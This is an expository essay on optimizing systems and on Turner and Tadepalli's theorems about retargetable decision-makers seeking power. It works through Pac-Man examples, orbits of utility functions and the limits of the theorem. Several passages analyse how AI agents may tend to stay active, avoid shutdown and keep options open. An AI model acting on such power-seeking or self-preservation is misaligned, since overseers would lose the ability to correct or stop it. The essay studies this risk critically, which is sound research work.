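# Parametric Retargetability and Systems with a Single Fixed Target

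## What is an optimizing system, and what is its target?

A system is parametrically retargetable if changing one parameter sends it to a different outcome, which it reaches as reliably as before. The term comes from the theory of AI risk, but simple examples show the difference between systems that have this property and systems that appear to lack it. A robot that carries a vase to a location stored in its memory will carry it somewhere else if someone changes the stored coordinates. A ball released in a bowl rolls to the bottom from wherever it starts. Both systems reach a particular outcome from many starting points and recover from a nudge. But nothing in the ball or the bowl corresponds to stored coordinates, so only the robot has an obvious parameter that someone could change to get a different outcome.

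To compare the two, we need a definition of "reaching an end" that covers both robots and balls. Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, proposed one that writers on AI alignment still cite. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any configuration in a large set, the basin of attraction, towards a much smaller target set ("target" for short), and keeps moving towards the same target when something disturbs it on the way. A configuration is a complete arrangement of the system's parts, and a disturbance is called a perturbation.

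The system here is the robot, vase and room together. Flint deliberately avoids starting from an agent that acts on a separate world, unlike Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose earlier definition measured optimization by how improbable an outcome would be without the agent that prefers it. Flint looks at whether the system recovers from disturbance, which requires no preferences.

His first example is a program that computes the square root of two. It searches for the x that minimizes (x² − 2)², which is never negative and equals zero exactly when x² = 2. The program starts with an estimate of 1.0, computes the slope there, which is 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts one thousandth of the slope from the estimate. At 1.0 the slope is −4, so the second estimate is 1.004, and the third is about 1.008. After well over a thousand steps, the slope is practically zero and the estimate is 1.41421356. This method is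 called gradient descent, and it is also used to train neural networks, in far more dimensions.

Suppose someone pauses the program mid-run and overwrites the estimate with 10. The slope there is 3,920, so the next estimate is 6.08, the one after is about 5.23, and later estimates fall back to 1.41421356. The interruption adds some steps but has no other effect. Flint points out that such recovery is rare in software. Overwriting a variable that a web server is using in the middle of a request would likely cause a crash or a wrong answer.

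Flint gives the basin of attraction as every number that the computer can represent, which is too large for the program he prints. Positive numbers up to about 15.8 all lead to √2. But the expression also reaches its lowest value at −√2, and an estimate overwritten with −1 ends up there. The slope is zero at exactly 0, so an estimate of 0 makes the program stop at once with the answer 0. Beyond about 22.4 in either direction, each correction overshoots so far that the estimate grows without limit. The definition still applies, since Flint allows that every basin has an outer edge, but the target depends on which side of zero the estimate starts from unless both roots count as members of the target set.

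### Two systems that do not qualify

A satellite in orbit fails the definition. Push it slightly and it takes up a slightly different orbit, with no tendency to go back to the old one. The orbit repeats, and a repeating path can look like a target, but a target has to draw in the paths around it and an ideal orbit does not. (Flint slips on this point late in the essay, where he offers a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a closed loop that a system settles into.)

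Daniel Filan uses the example of a bottle cap to challenge definitions of optimization. A cap confines water molecules to a tiny fraction of the places where they could otherwise be, yet calling it an optimizer seems absurd. Flint answers that the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the basin is no larger than the target set. His answer doesn't depend on choosing that basin. If the basin included every position in the room, the system still wouldn't qualify, because a molecule outside a capped bottle has no tendency to end up inside. If a one-way cap let molecules in but never out, water would slowly collect in the bottle, and the system would qualify.

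The definition still covers a great deal, including balls in valleys and growing trees. A reviewer of Flint's essay objected that it leaves out learning, the ability to steer towards an outcome in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one is real, and that without learning the concept lumps AI together with pandemics and runaway warming. By contrast, Dovetail, a research group that works on the mathematical theory of agents, accepts in *Defining optimization* that anything with an attractor (the standard mathematical term for a target set) counts as an optimizer, and regards agents as the more interesting subclass. The wide definition is more useful for comparing balls with AI systems, since a narrower one would exclude the balls.

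Flint proposes three measures of how optimizing systems differ. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand, and how severe they can be, before it stops moving toward its target. A barrier stops a ball that is rolling alone, but a ball accompanied by a capable robot gets past it. Duality is the degree to which the system divides into two parts, one of which acts on the other. A system made up of a robot and a vase divides this way, but a tree does not. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target while leaving it an optimizing system.

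### State and parameter

The state of a system is whatever changes as the system runs. A parameter stays fixed during a run and shapes how the state changes. In symbols, one step of the system is

x(t+1) = F(x(t), θ)

where x is the state, θ the parameter and F the rule that takes each state to the next. Every value of θ comes with its own target set T(θ) and its own basin B(θ). Disturb x, and the system still heads for T(θ), provided that the disturbed x lies in B(θ). Change θ to some other value θ′, and the system heads for T(θ′), which may or may not be the same place.

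In the square-root program x is the current estimate. The constant 2 in the expression is a parameter: replace it with 3, and the same program from the same start delivers √3, about 1.732. The step size of one thousandth is a parameter too, but changing it does not move the target. With a step size of one ten-thousandth the program needs roughly ten times as many steps, and the outer limit beyond which it breaks down moves from 22.4 to about 70.7, yet it still finds √2. (A step size above 0.125 simply ruins the program, because √2 then repels nearby estimates.)

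A system is retargetable, in the ordinary sense, when a small change or a new parameter value gives it a different target and it still works as well as before. A fixed-target system has the same target for every value of the parameter being considered. Whether a system has a fixed target therefore depends on which parameter is meant. The square-root program, for example, is a fixed-target system with respect to its step size, over the range where it works, but it is retargetable with respect to the constant 2.

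The distinction between state and parameter is not a physical one. Flint counts all of a computer's atoms as part of its configuration, which therefore includes both the memory cells that hold the constant 2 and those that hold the estimate. The state is the part that changes during a run, and the parameters are the part that stays fixed. This distinction also settles a small dispute about the definition. The reviewer who found learning missing from the definition also called its clause about perturbations redundant, because a system that is still inside its basin after a disturbance will, by definition, reach the target. That is correct for disturbances of the state, but if a disturbance changes the stored 2, the program converges just as smoothly on a different number.

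Three simple systems serve as test cases for these ideas.

- A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a set point, the value that it is there to maintain, and switches the heating on when the room is colder and off when it is warmer. The temperature is the state and the set point is a parameter, so turning the dial moves the target.
- The homeostat is a machine that the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built in the late 1940s out of four interconnected electromagnetic units, each with a needle whose position affects the other three. When a needle strays outside its permitted range, a switch changes that unit's connections to another random setting, and it keeps doing so until all the needles settle near the middle.
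- A ball in a bowl loses energy to friction and comes to rest at the lowest point. Its position and velocity are its state, and the only candidates for a parameter are features of its surroundings, such as the shape of the bowl.

### The choice of configuration space

The main objection to Flint's definition is that it compares the sizes of two sets, and those sizes depend on how one chooses to describe the system. Suppose a ball rolls in a groove with 100 distinguishable positions, and its target is the one at the bottom. If we add to the description ten unrelated switches that all turn off after every step, the system has 102,400 configurations (100 × 2¹⁰) and still only one target. The target then appears to be about a thousand times narrower, although the ball rolls exactly as it did before. Adding enough irrelevant dimensions like these can make any basin as large as one likes. The same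 problem arises in less contrived cases. A program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero has a basin that doubles with every bit of memory added to the variable, but nobody would say that its task has become harder.

*Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* notes a further difficulty with infinite spaces. A narrow interval around √2 contains as many numbers as the whole set of positive numbers, so if the target is such an interval, it is no smaller than the basin when size is measured by counting.

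One reply is to require the simplest adequate description, which would leave out the idle switches. This helps with the contrived cases, but people can disagree about what is simplest and so might rate the same system very differently. A more developed reply is to replace counting with probability, by assigning a probability to each region of the configuration space and asking how improbable the target is. Dovetail measures optimization along these lines, in bits, so a ball that ends up in a region of probability 1 in 100 accounts for about 6.6 bits. This approach works for infinite spaces. It also handles the switches if the chosen distribution already has them nearly always off, but if it makes on and off equally likely, they add ten spurious bits. The measure therefore still depends on an arbitrary choice, now of the distribution rather than the space. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization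 and Optimization* (2022) makes the general point that how narrow a target looks depends on choices about how to describe the size of the space.

The boundary of the system is also a choice. A real satellite in low orbit passes through thin air, which slows it and eventually brings it down. If the air counts as part of the system, the satellite becomes an optimizing system whose target is wreckage on the ground. If the satellite also has a small rocket that corrects its course, the target is the chosen orbit for as long as the fuel lasts. One can even pick the target afterward, by declaring that the system was optimizing for whatever happened. Dovetail does not regard this as a serious threat, but grants that a good definition has to make clear what is wrong with it, and adds that the field has no accepted formal definition yet.

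These objections weaken claims about how strongly a system optimizes more than claims about where its target is. Adding ten idle switches leaves the ball's target at the bottom of the groove, with the switches off, for every value of the parameter, so dummy dimensions like these cannot make a fixed-target system retargetable. Moving the boundary can, because the ball has one target if the bowl is a permanent fixture but may have many if the bowl's shape counts as a parameter.

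Another weakness concerns pursuits with no end point. Flint mentions a person who works to make money. There is no largest possible bank balance, so this system has no final state to settle in. Dovetail handles such cases by defining an optimizing system as one that moves up a given ordering of states, from worse to better. If the ordering has a top that the system can reach, the top is the target set and the two definitions largely agree. The ordering is then a natural candidate for the parameter, since a different ordering of the same states will usually have a different top.

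Retargetability became a question in its own right because of parameters of this kind, especially reward functions and utility functions. Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved theorems in which retargetability leads to a tendency to gain power, meaning to choose actions that keep many outcomes reachable, such as staying switched on. Their proofs count parameter settings, and a ball in a bowl seems to have no setting that would send it anywhere but the bottom.

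## What does the retargetability theorem prove?

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) introduces its argument with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can finish the game by eating either a cherry or an apple. These are the only three outcomes. Outcome set A contains only death, and outcome set B contains the two fruits.

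A maximizer is the easiest player to analyse. Its parameter is a utility function, which assigns a number to each ending, and the player always picks the ending with the highest number. If the numbers are 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign them to the three endings.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | The maximizer picks | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death | A |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death | A |
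| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | B |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | B |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | B |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | B |

A fruit wins in four rows and death wins in two because the 10 can be assigned to any of the three endings, and two of those are fruit. The result doesn't depend on how appealing fruit is.

Each row in which death wins has two partners in which a fruit wins. In the row 10, 5, 0, exchanging the numbers for death and cherry gives 5, 10, 0, and exchanging those for death and apple gives 0, 5, 10. The same two exchanges turn 10, 0, 5 into 0, 10, 5 and 5, 0, 10. These four rows all differ, so a fruit must win at least twice as often as death. The general theorem applies the same reasoning to other decision procedures and to larger sets of outcomes.

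### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

There are infinitely many utility functions, so nobody can count how many of them lead to fruit. Turner and Tadepalli instead sort parameters into finite groups called orbits. A permutation φ is a rearrangement of the outcomes, and φ·θ is the parameter θ after the rearrangement. The orbit of θ is the set of all its permuted versions. The six rows of the table form one orbit. Orbits are smaller when numbers repeat. For example, the utilities 1, 0, 0 have an orbit of three, and 5, 5, 5 has an orbit of one. Every utility function belongs to exactly one orbit.

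Now write f(X | θ) for the probability that the procedure picks an outcome from set X when its parameter is θ. A parameter favours B if f(B | θ) is greater than f(A | θ), and favours A if it is smaller. If the two are equal, the parameter favours neither. Definition 3.2 in the paper then gives "most" a precise meaning. B beats A for most parameters, by a factor of n, when every orbit satisfies

(number of members that favour B) ≥ n × (number of members that favour A).

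Turner and Tadepalli abbreviate this to f(B | θ) ≥ⁿ_most f(A | θ). For the Pac-Man maximizer, n is 2. The orbit in the table satisfies the inequality because 4 ≥ 2 × 2, and the orbit of 1, 0, 0 satisfies it because 2 ≥ 2 × 1. The orbit of 5, 5, 5 contains only a tie, so it satisfies the inequality because 0 ≥ 2 × 0.

The inequality implies that at least n/(n + 1) of the members of each orbit, or two-thirds when n = 2, either favour B or tie. It does not by itself imply that a majority of parameters favour B, because ties count for neither side.

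### From retargeting to counting

The theorem requires a condition on the decision procedure that guarantees enough B-favouring partners. The basic version is simple retargetability (definition 3.3). A procedure is simply retargetable from A to B if a single permutation φ turns every parameter θ that favours A into a parameter φ·θ that favours B. Swapping death and cherry does this for the maximizer, because if death had the highest utility before the swap, cherry has it afterwards.

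Retargetability in the ordinary sense requires only that some new parameter value produce a new target. This condition also requires that the new value be a permutation of the old one, and that the same permutation work for every parameter that favours A. However, the condition only has to hold in one direction. The maximizer is retargetable from death to fruit but not from fruit to death, because a permutation keeps different utility functions different, so it can't map the four rows of the table that favour fruit onto the two that favour death.

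Simple retargetability guarantees a factor of 1, meaning that B-favouring parameters are at least as numerous as A-favouring ones in each orbit. To get a larger factor, Turner and Tadepalli use n permutations at once. Under definition 3.5 a procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, one can choose permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that meet these requirements:

- Each φᵢ turns every A-favouring member of the orbit into a parameter that favours B.
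- Every permuted parameter belongs to Θ, the set of parameters under consideration.
- Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even if they start from different A-favouring members.

The parameter can be something other than a utility function. For example, Turner and Tadepalli describe a procedure whose parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6. It picks death at 1 and fruit at every other setting. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers retargets the procedure from death to fruit, so it is 5-fold retargetable.

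The requirement about Θ matters when Θ excludes some parameters. For example, if Θ contains only utility functions that rank death first, exchanging death and cherry produces a function outside Θ, so the theorem does not apply.

The ban on duplicates prevents double counting, as another of their constructions illustrates. The parameter is now the numbers 1, 2 and 3 in some order, assigned to death, cherry and apple respectively. The procedure favours death for the orders (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1), and favours fruit for the other three. Swapping the numbers for death and cherry turns each death-favouring order into a fruit-favouring one, and so does swapping the numbers for death and apple. This doesn't make fruit-favouring orders twice as common, because both swaps produce the same three orders. For example, (1, 3, 2) becomes (3, 1, 2) under the cherry swap, and (2, 1, 3) becomes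 (3, 1, 2) under the apple swap.

By Theorem 3.6, if a procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B, then B beats A for most parameters by a factor of n.

The proof is short. Take any orbit, and let O_A be its A-favouring members and O_B its B-favouring members. Apply φ₁ to everything in O_A. All the results lie in O_B, and there are as many of them as there are members of O_A, because a permutation never merges two different parameters. The same holds for φ₂ and each of the others. This gives n groups inside O_B, each as large as O_A, and the ban on duplicates means that no two groups share a member. So

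|O_B| ≥ |φ₁·O_A| + … + |φₙ·O_A| = n × |O_A|,

where the bars stand for the number of members. An orbit with no A-favouring members satisfies the inequality automatically. The proof makes no assumption about how the procedure reaches its decisions, how intelligent it is or what the outcomes are.

### Why the decision-maker need not be optimal

The theorem grew out of an earlier result that covered only perfect maximizers. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied finite Markov decision processes, a standard model of sequential choice in which an agent moves among a finite number of states, and its current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. They proved that in many environments where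 the agent can shut down or die, most reward functions in each orbit make it optimal to stay active and keep options open. They defined "most" as in the n = 1 case of definition 3.2. They also conjectured that if going right offers 500 times as many options as going left, going right is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli proved this conjecture in an appendix.

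Optimality was a serious restriction, because trained AI systems are rarely optimal at anything complicated and some researchers have proposed systems designed to stop short of maximizing. The best-known example is the satisficer, which in Turner and Tadepalli's version picks with equal probability among all outcomes whose utility reaches a threshold. The next table gives the probability that each of four procedures ends up with fruit. The Boltzmann chooser picks an outcome with probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the outcome's utility and T, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. Here T = 1 and the satisficer's threshold is 3.

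| Death, cherry, apple | Maximizer | Minimizer | Boltzmann chooser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |

The minimizer picks the outcome with the lowest utility. Like the maximizer, it favours death in two rows and fruit in four, but the two rows where it favours death are different. Minimizing a utility function is the same as maximizing its negative, so the result also holds for the minimizer.

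With the satisficer, fruit wins in two rows, the other four are ties, and death never wins. (Turner and Tadepalli write in the caption of their table that two-thirds of the permutations strictly favour fruit under all four procedures, which is a mistake in the satisficer's case.) The theorem still holds, since 2 ≥ 2 × 0. Averaged over the six rows, the satisficer's chance of getting fruit is two-thirds.

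Changing the threshold changes the pattern, but death is never favored in more rows than fruit. At a threshold of 7, only the outcome worth 10 qualifies, so the satisficer behaves like the maximizer. At 0, every outcome qualifies, so fruit has a two-thirds chance in every row. Above 10, no outcome qualifies, and fruit and death tie in every row.

These procedures have one property in common: each responds to the utility of an outcome and ignores its name. If death and cherry exchange both their labels and their utilities, the probabilities move with them. Retargetability follows from this property. Let p(X | u) be the probability of picking from X under utility function u, let φ be the exchange of death and cherry, and suppose u favours death, so that p(A | u) > p(B | u). The exchange carries A, which contains only death, onto φ·A, which contains only cherry and lies inside B. Then

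p(B | φ·u) ≥ p(φ·A | φ·u) = p(A | u) > p(B | u) ≥ p(φ·A | u) = p(A | φ·u).

The two "≥" steps hold because a procedure is at least as likely to pick from a set as from a part of it. The two equalities hold because relabelling outcomes and utilities together changes nothing. Comparing the two ends of the chain shows that φ·u favours fruit.

The argument doesn't depend on maximizing, so it covers many procedures. Turner and Tadepalli include one that draws k options at random and takes the best, and the quantilizer, which ranks options by utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution. More generally, the result covers any procedure whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the options. This includes a player that picks whichever ending has utility closest to 5. That player picks death in two rows of the table and fruit in four.

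For quantilizers, the theorem requires a uniform base distribution, in which all options start out equally likely. Suppose instead that the base distribution gives death a probability of 0.9 and each of the two fruits 0.05, and that the quantilizer samples from the top half, ranked by utility. Even when death has the lowest utility, the fruits fill only 0.1 of the 0.5 probability in the top half, and death fills the other 0.4. The quantilizer then picks death with probability 0.8, and with a higher probability in the other rows. Death is favoured in all six rows because the quantilizer's choice depends on the names of the outcomes, through the base distribution.

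### Why B must contain copies of A

The larger set usually wins in the Pac-Man example, but this is not true in general when choices lead to gambles instead of certain outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli represent a gamble as a list of probabilities. With the endings in the same order as before, (1, 0, 0) is certain death and (0, 0.3, 0.7) is a 30% chance of the cherry and a 70% chance of the apple. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of each probability times the corresponding utility.

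Turner has given a counterexample with one option in A and two in B:

A = {(1, 0, 0)} and B = {(0, 0.3, 0.7), (0, 0.7, 0.3)}.

A maximizer chooses A under four of the six permutations of the utilities 10, 9 and 0, although B has twice as many members. If death is worth 10, it chooses A because the better gamble in B is worth at most 0.7 × 9 = 6.3. If death is worth 9, it still chooses A because the better gamble is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. It chooses B only when death is worth 0, since the better gamble is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7.

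Whether A or B wins in more permutations depends on the utilities. With 10, 5 and 0, death at utility 5 loses to a gamble worth 7, and B wins in four of the six permutations. When the lowest utility is 0 and the highest is 10, A wins in most permutations if the middle one is above 7. Definition 3.2 requires the inequality to hold in every orbit, so a single orbit like that of 10, 9, 0 disproves the claim.

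B does not contain a copy of A. Permuting the outcomes can turn certain death into a certain cherry or a certain apple, but B contains neither, and no permutation turns a certainty into a 70–30 gamble. In Turner and Tadepalli's definition, B contains n copies of A if there are n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ that each consist of pairwise swaps, carry A onto some part of B, and leave the copies made by the others in place. In the original game, B contains two copies of A, because swapping death with cherry carries {death} onto {cherry} and leaves {apple} alone, while swapping death with apple carries {death} onto {apple} and leaves {cherry} alone. The swaps must also leave the full menu of available options unchanged, as they do when the menu consists of the three certain endings.

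For procedures that depend only on expected utility, n copies give a factor of n, because leaving the other copies in place rules out duplicates. Suppose that u and v both favour death, and that exchanging death with cherry in u gives the same utility function w as exchanging death with apple in v. The first exchange doesn't affect apple, so apple is as likely under u as under w. Apple is also as likely under w as death is under v. Since u favours death over fruit, death is more likely than apple under u, and therefore more likely under u than under v. The same argument with the two exchanges reversed shows that death is more likely under v than under u. This is a contradiction, so no such w exists.

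The theorem does not establish how often real environments contain such copies. Turner and colleagues expected approximate copies to be common because many environments are regular. For example, if a robot can reach three similar rooms, the places where it might end up in one room correspond to places in the others. They also acknowledged that irregular randomness makes exact similarity hard to satisfy. The 30–70 gambles are a small example of this. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which discusses such theorems, points to their substantial assumptions about the decision situations an agent faces.

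### From "more outcomes" to "power"

Theorem 3.6 concerns any two sets A and B and never uses the word "power", which Turner and Tadepalli add as an interpretation. On this reading, going right counts as seeking power because Pac-Man must stay alive to reach the fruits, and staying alive lets him do things he couldn't do if he were dead.

The earlier work on optimal policies gives this idea a numerical form. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

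POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Here R is a reward function, and R(s) is the reward for being in state s. V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can expect from s onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 at each step. The average is taken over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) excludes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front keeps the quantity finite as γ approaches 1.

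Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and remain there, the POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers, because the agent can choose the state with the higher reward.

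States that can reach more outcomes usually have more POWER, but not always. Turner and colleagues constructed an environment in which most reward functions make it optimal to bypass the state with more POWER. This is possible because POWER is an average, which a few reward functions with large gains can raise, while the orbit count depends only on how many reward functions favour each option.

The implications also depend on whether the decision procedure is retargetable over actions or over outcomes. Suppose Pac-Man has five possible moves, four of them fatal. If his parameter assigns a value to each move and he makes the one he values most, he chooses the safe move in only one-fifth of the permutations of five different values. If the parameter instead assigns values to final outcomes, and staying alive makes many of them reachable, he stays alive for most parameters. Turner and Tadepalli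 consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, but also less useful in practice.

The list of outcomes depends on how we choose to describe the game, much as Flint's definition of optimization depended on the choice of configuration space. If the description distinguishes death in three different corridors, the list has three deaths and two fruits. A maximizer that assigns a different utility to each of the five outcomes then picks a death in three-fifths of the permutations, although the maze and the ghosts are the same. The mathematics is equally valid under either description, so to conclude that a procedure tends to seek power, one has to argue separately that the outcomes on the list are the ones its parameter really distinguishes.

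### What "tends" means

In the title of Turner and Tadepalli's paper, "tend" means that retargetable decision-makers pick from the larger set for most parameter settings, in the sense of definition 3.2. The majority grows with the number of copies. With two copies, at least two-thirds of each orbit favours B or ties; the minimum is four-fifths with four copies and about 99.8% with 500. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) describes the result as showing that the more power is at stake, the greater the proportion of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking.

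Such a proportion can be read as the probability that an actual system will seek power only if every member of an orbit is equally likely. Suppose a designer chooses the utilities 10, 5 and 0 for death, cherry and apple with probability 0.9, and each of the other five permutations with probability 0.02. The maximizer then picks death with probability 0.92. The theorem is still true, because four of the six permutations favour fruit, but the designer chooses one of those four with a probability of only 0.08.

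Turner and colleagues made this point themselves in a footnote. They explained that their "most" gives equal weight to each member of an orbit, while in practice some members may be more likely than others. They added that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which the count doesn't reflect. But they thought these efforts might not help much, since it may be hard to specify a reward function that avoids harmful power-seeking.

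The count is even less informative once someone has fixed the parameter. A maximizer with the utilities 10, 5, 0 picks death every time, regardless of the four other permutations. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise describes the theorem's tendencies as generic across goals and "not facts about any fixed agent". Thorstad (2026) similarly argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent acts on its own values, not on permuted versions of them.

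Majorities of this kind also cannot be combined. Suppose two-thirds of an orbit favours moving left over shutting down, and two-thirds favours moving right over moving left. The two groups may share only one-third of the orbit, so we cannot conclude that most members rank right above left and left above shutdown. Turner and colleagues warn about this because their results compare options only in pairs.

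## Why does the theorem's counting fail for a system with one target?

The theorem compares how many parameter settings favour each of two outcome sets, so it is informative only if different settings can produce different choices. A fixed-target system makes the same choice at every setting. Written as a decision function, it satisfies

f(X | θ) = f(X | θ′)

for every outcome set X and every pair of parameters θ and θ′. Turner and Tadepalli give an example that they call p_stubborn. In the Pac-Man game, p_stubborn is a player that chooses death whatever utilities the three endings have:

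p_stubborn(A | θ) = 1 and p_stubborn(B | θ) = 0 for every θ.

They describe this function as non-retargetable, and they later list non-retargetable decision-making among the situations where their results are "not concerning or not applicable". The theorem does not apply to the stubborn player, but whether that player is concerning depends on which ending it always chooses. Comparing it with a second player that always chooses the cherry shows why.

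### Two players that ignore their parameter

The following comparison applies the paper's definitions to both players. It is not one of the paper's own theorems.

The first player's target, death, lies in A. The orbit of the utilities 10, 5 and 0 has six members, all of which favour death. Retargetability from death to fruit requires a permutation that turns each of them into a parameter that favours fruit, but every permutation produces one of the same six, so the condition fails. The conclusion also fails, because Definition 3.2 requires at least n times as many fruit-favouring members as death-favouring ones, and 0 ≥ n × 6 is false for every n ≥ 1.

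The second player's target, the cherry, lies in B. The condition applies to "every parameter that favours death", and there are no such parameters, so it is vacuously true, meaning that no counterexample can exist. The other two requirements of definition 3.5 also concern only permuted versions of death-favouring parameters, so they hold vacuously too. The player is therefore n-fold retargetable from death to fruit for every n, and the conclusion holds for every n, since 6 ≥ n × 0. For example, fruit beats death by a factor of n even when n is a million, although the game has only two pieces of fruit. For the maximizer, the factor was 2, which matched the number of fruits, but here the factor has no connection with the size of B.

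The same reasoning covers any procedure that ignores its parameter, including one that chooses at random. The condition and the conclusion both hold for every n if the procedure is at least as likely to pick from B as from A, and both fail for every n otherwise. A player whose target lies in neither set produces only ties, so it falls under the first case. For a system with one target, the result therefore depends only on where the target lies. Checking a single parameter setting is enough, because the other five members of the orbit and the infinitely many other utility functions all give the same result.

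This removes the theorem's main practical advantage. Turner and Tadepalli value their result because it describes what most parameter settings lead to, even when nobody can compute the decision for any single setting. With a fixed-target system, checking whether the condition holds requires first finding out what the system chooses, and the theorem then adds no information.

A claim that a system is non-retargetable must also specify a direction. The player that always dies is not retargetable from death to fruit, but it is vacuously retargetable from fruit to death because no parameter makes it favour fruit.

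### Retargetable is not the same as steerable

Turner and Tadepalli include a vacuous case. Their function p_rand gives each outcome equal probability whatever its parameter, so changing utilities cannot steer it. In Pac-Man, it selects a fruit with probability 2/3 at every setting, and they count it as retargetable from death to fruit. In a later example with five possible actions, where B contains four of them, they call it "(trivially)" retargetable because the probability of B is 4/5, against 1/5 for the remaining action, under every parameter.

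The next table compares the four players. "Steerable" means that changing the utilities can change the choice.

| Player | Steerable? | Retargetable from death to fruit? | Does fruit beat death for most parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | yes | yes | yes, by a factor of 2 |
| Always death | no | no | no |
| Always cherry | no | yes, vacuously | yes, by any factor |
| Random ending | no | yes, vacuously | yes, by any factor |

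A steerable system doesn't necessarily meet the formal condition either. For example, swapping two utilities can change the maximizer's choice from the cherry to death, but the maximizer is not retargetable from fruit to death.

The random player usually ends up with fruit because two of the three endings are fruit. This is a count of outcomes, so it would be the same if the player had no parameter. The random player must also be able to reach whichever ending it picks. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. A Pac-Man that moved at random might well meet the ghost long before it reached any fruit.

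### One-sided procedures in a real game

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Turner and Tadepalli use it to ask which training algorithms produce players that leave the first room. The parameter is a list of four numbers, the rewards for holding each kind of item at the end. DQN, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to train a player that leaves, whatever the four numbers are. A reward for a sword in another room has no effect on training if the player never gets there.

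DQN therefore resembles the player that always dies, with "stay in the first room" as A and "leave" as B. The resemblance holds only for these two sets, since different rewards might still change what the player does inside the room. DQN stays in the first room because it explores poorly, so a better algorithm with the same four numbers as its parameter could behave differently.

Turner and Tadepalli's next example is such an algorithm that can explore three more rooms. In the first room, a player can finish with a key or with nothing. In the larger area, it can also finish with a sword, or with a sword and a key. They assume that every item has a positive reward and no two rewards are equal, and argue that swapping the rewards for key and sword turns a player that stays for the key into one that leaves for the sword. But with positive rewards, a sword and a key together are always worth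 more than a key alone. If the algorithm reliably trains players to get the best of these four results, they leave the room under every permitted setting. The algorithm is still retargetable from staying to leaving, as Turner and Tadepalli say, but only vacuously, because there is no setting where a player stays and the swap would have to make it leave.

### A ball in a groove and a heater without a dial

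*The ground of optimization* gives a ball in a steep valley as one example of a single-target system. To apply the theorem to it, we need outcomes and a parameter. Let the outcomes be the 100 positions in a groove, and let the parameter be their utilities, with a different number painted under each position. The ball rolls to the bottom no matter how the numbers are arranged.

Suppose first that A contains only the bottom and B contains the other 99 positions. B contains 99 copies of A, so for any procedure that depends only on expected utility, the arrangements favouring B would outnumber those favouring A by a factor of 99. For the ball, all of the more than 10¹⁵⁷ ways to rearrange the numbers favour A. Now suppose A contains only the position at the left rim and B contains the other 99, including the bottom. B again contains 99 copies of A, but every arrangement now favours B. The ball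 and the sizes of the sets are the same in both cases, and the results are opposite because the bottom has moved from A to B.

Unlike the shape of the groove, painted numbers are an artificial parameter, chosen because they don't affect the ball. A self-regulating heater has a more realistic parameter that leaves the target nearly unchanged. Its heating element is made of a material whose electrical resistance rises steeply around a particular temperature. While the element is cooler than that, it draws a large current and warms up. As it approaches that temperature, the current and heat output fall, so the element regulates its own temperature without a dial.

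Suppose the steep rise is at 120 °C and the supply voltage can be 200, 220 or 240 volts. The higher voltages may leave the element slightly hotter, so the target here is the band from 110 to 130 °C. If A is that band and B is every other temperature, all three voltages favour A. Swapping the voltages around doesn't change this, so the condition fails. If A is instead every temperature below 100 °C and B is every temperature from 100 °C up, all three voltages favour B and the condition holds vacuously. An engineer who knows that the element settles near 120 °C can work out both results without the theorem.

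### A sufficient condition

Turner and Tadepalli present retargetability as a sufficient condition for the tendencies they describe. The tendencies are guaranteed wherever a system meets that condition, but they may or may not occur in a system that doesn't.

The tendency can occur without the condition. Adding an orange to the Pac-Man game gives it four endings. Suppose the only utility functions allowed are the six that give two endings a utility of 1 and the other two a utility of 0. These form a single orbit. A player that maximizes utility and breaks ties in favour of death picks death in the three cases where death is worth 1, and a fruit in the other three. Since 3 ≥ 1 × 3, the inequality in definition 3.2 holds with n = 1.

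But no permutation turns all three death-favouring functions into fruit-favouring ones. The first function gives a utility of 1 to death and the cherry, the second to death and the apple, and the third to death and the orange. A permutation gives death the utility that some ending had before. If that ending is death itself, death is still worth 1 in all three functions. If it is a fruit, death is still worth 1 in the function where it shared the 1s with that fruit. So at least one of the three functions still favours death, and the condition fails even though the count is what the theorem would have implied.

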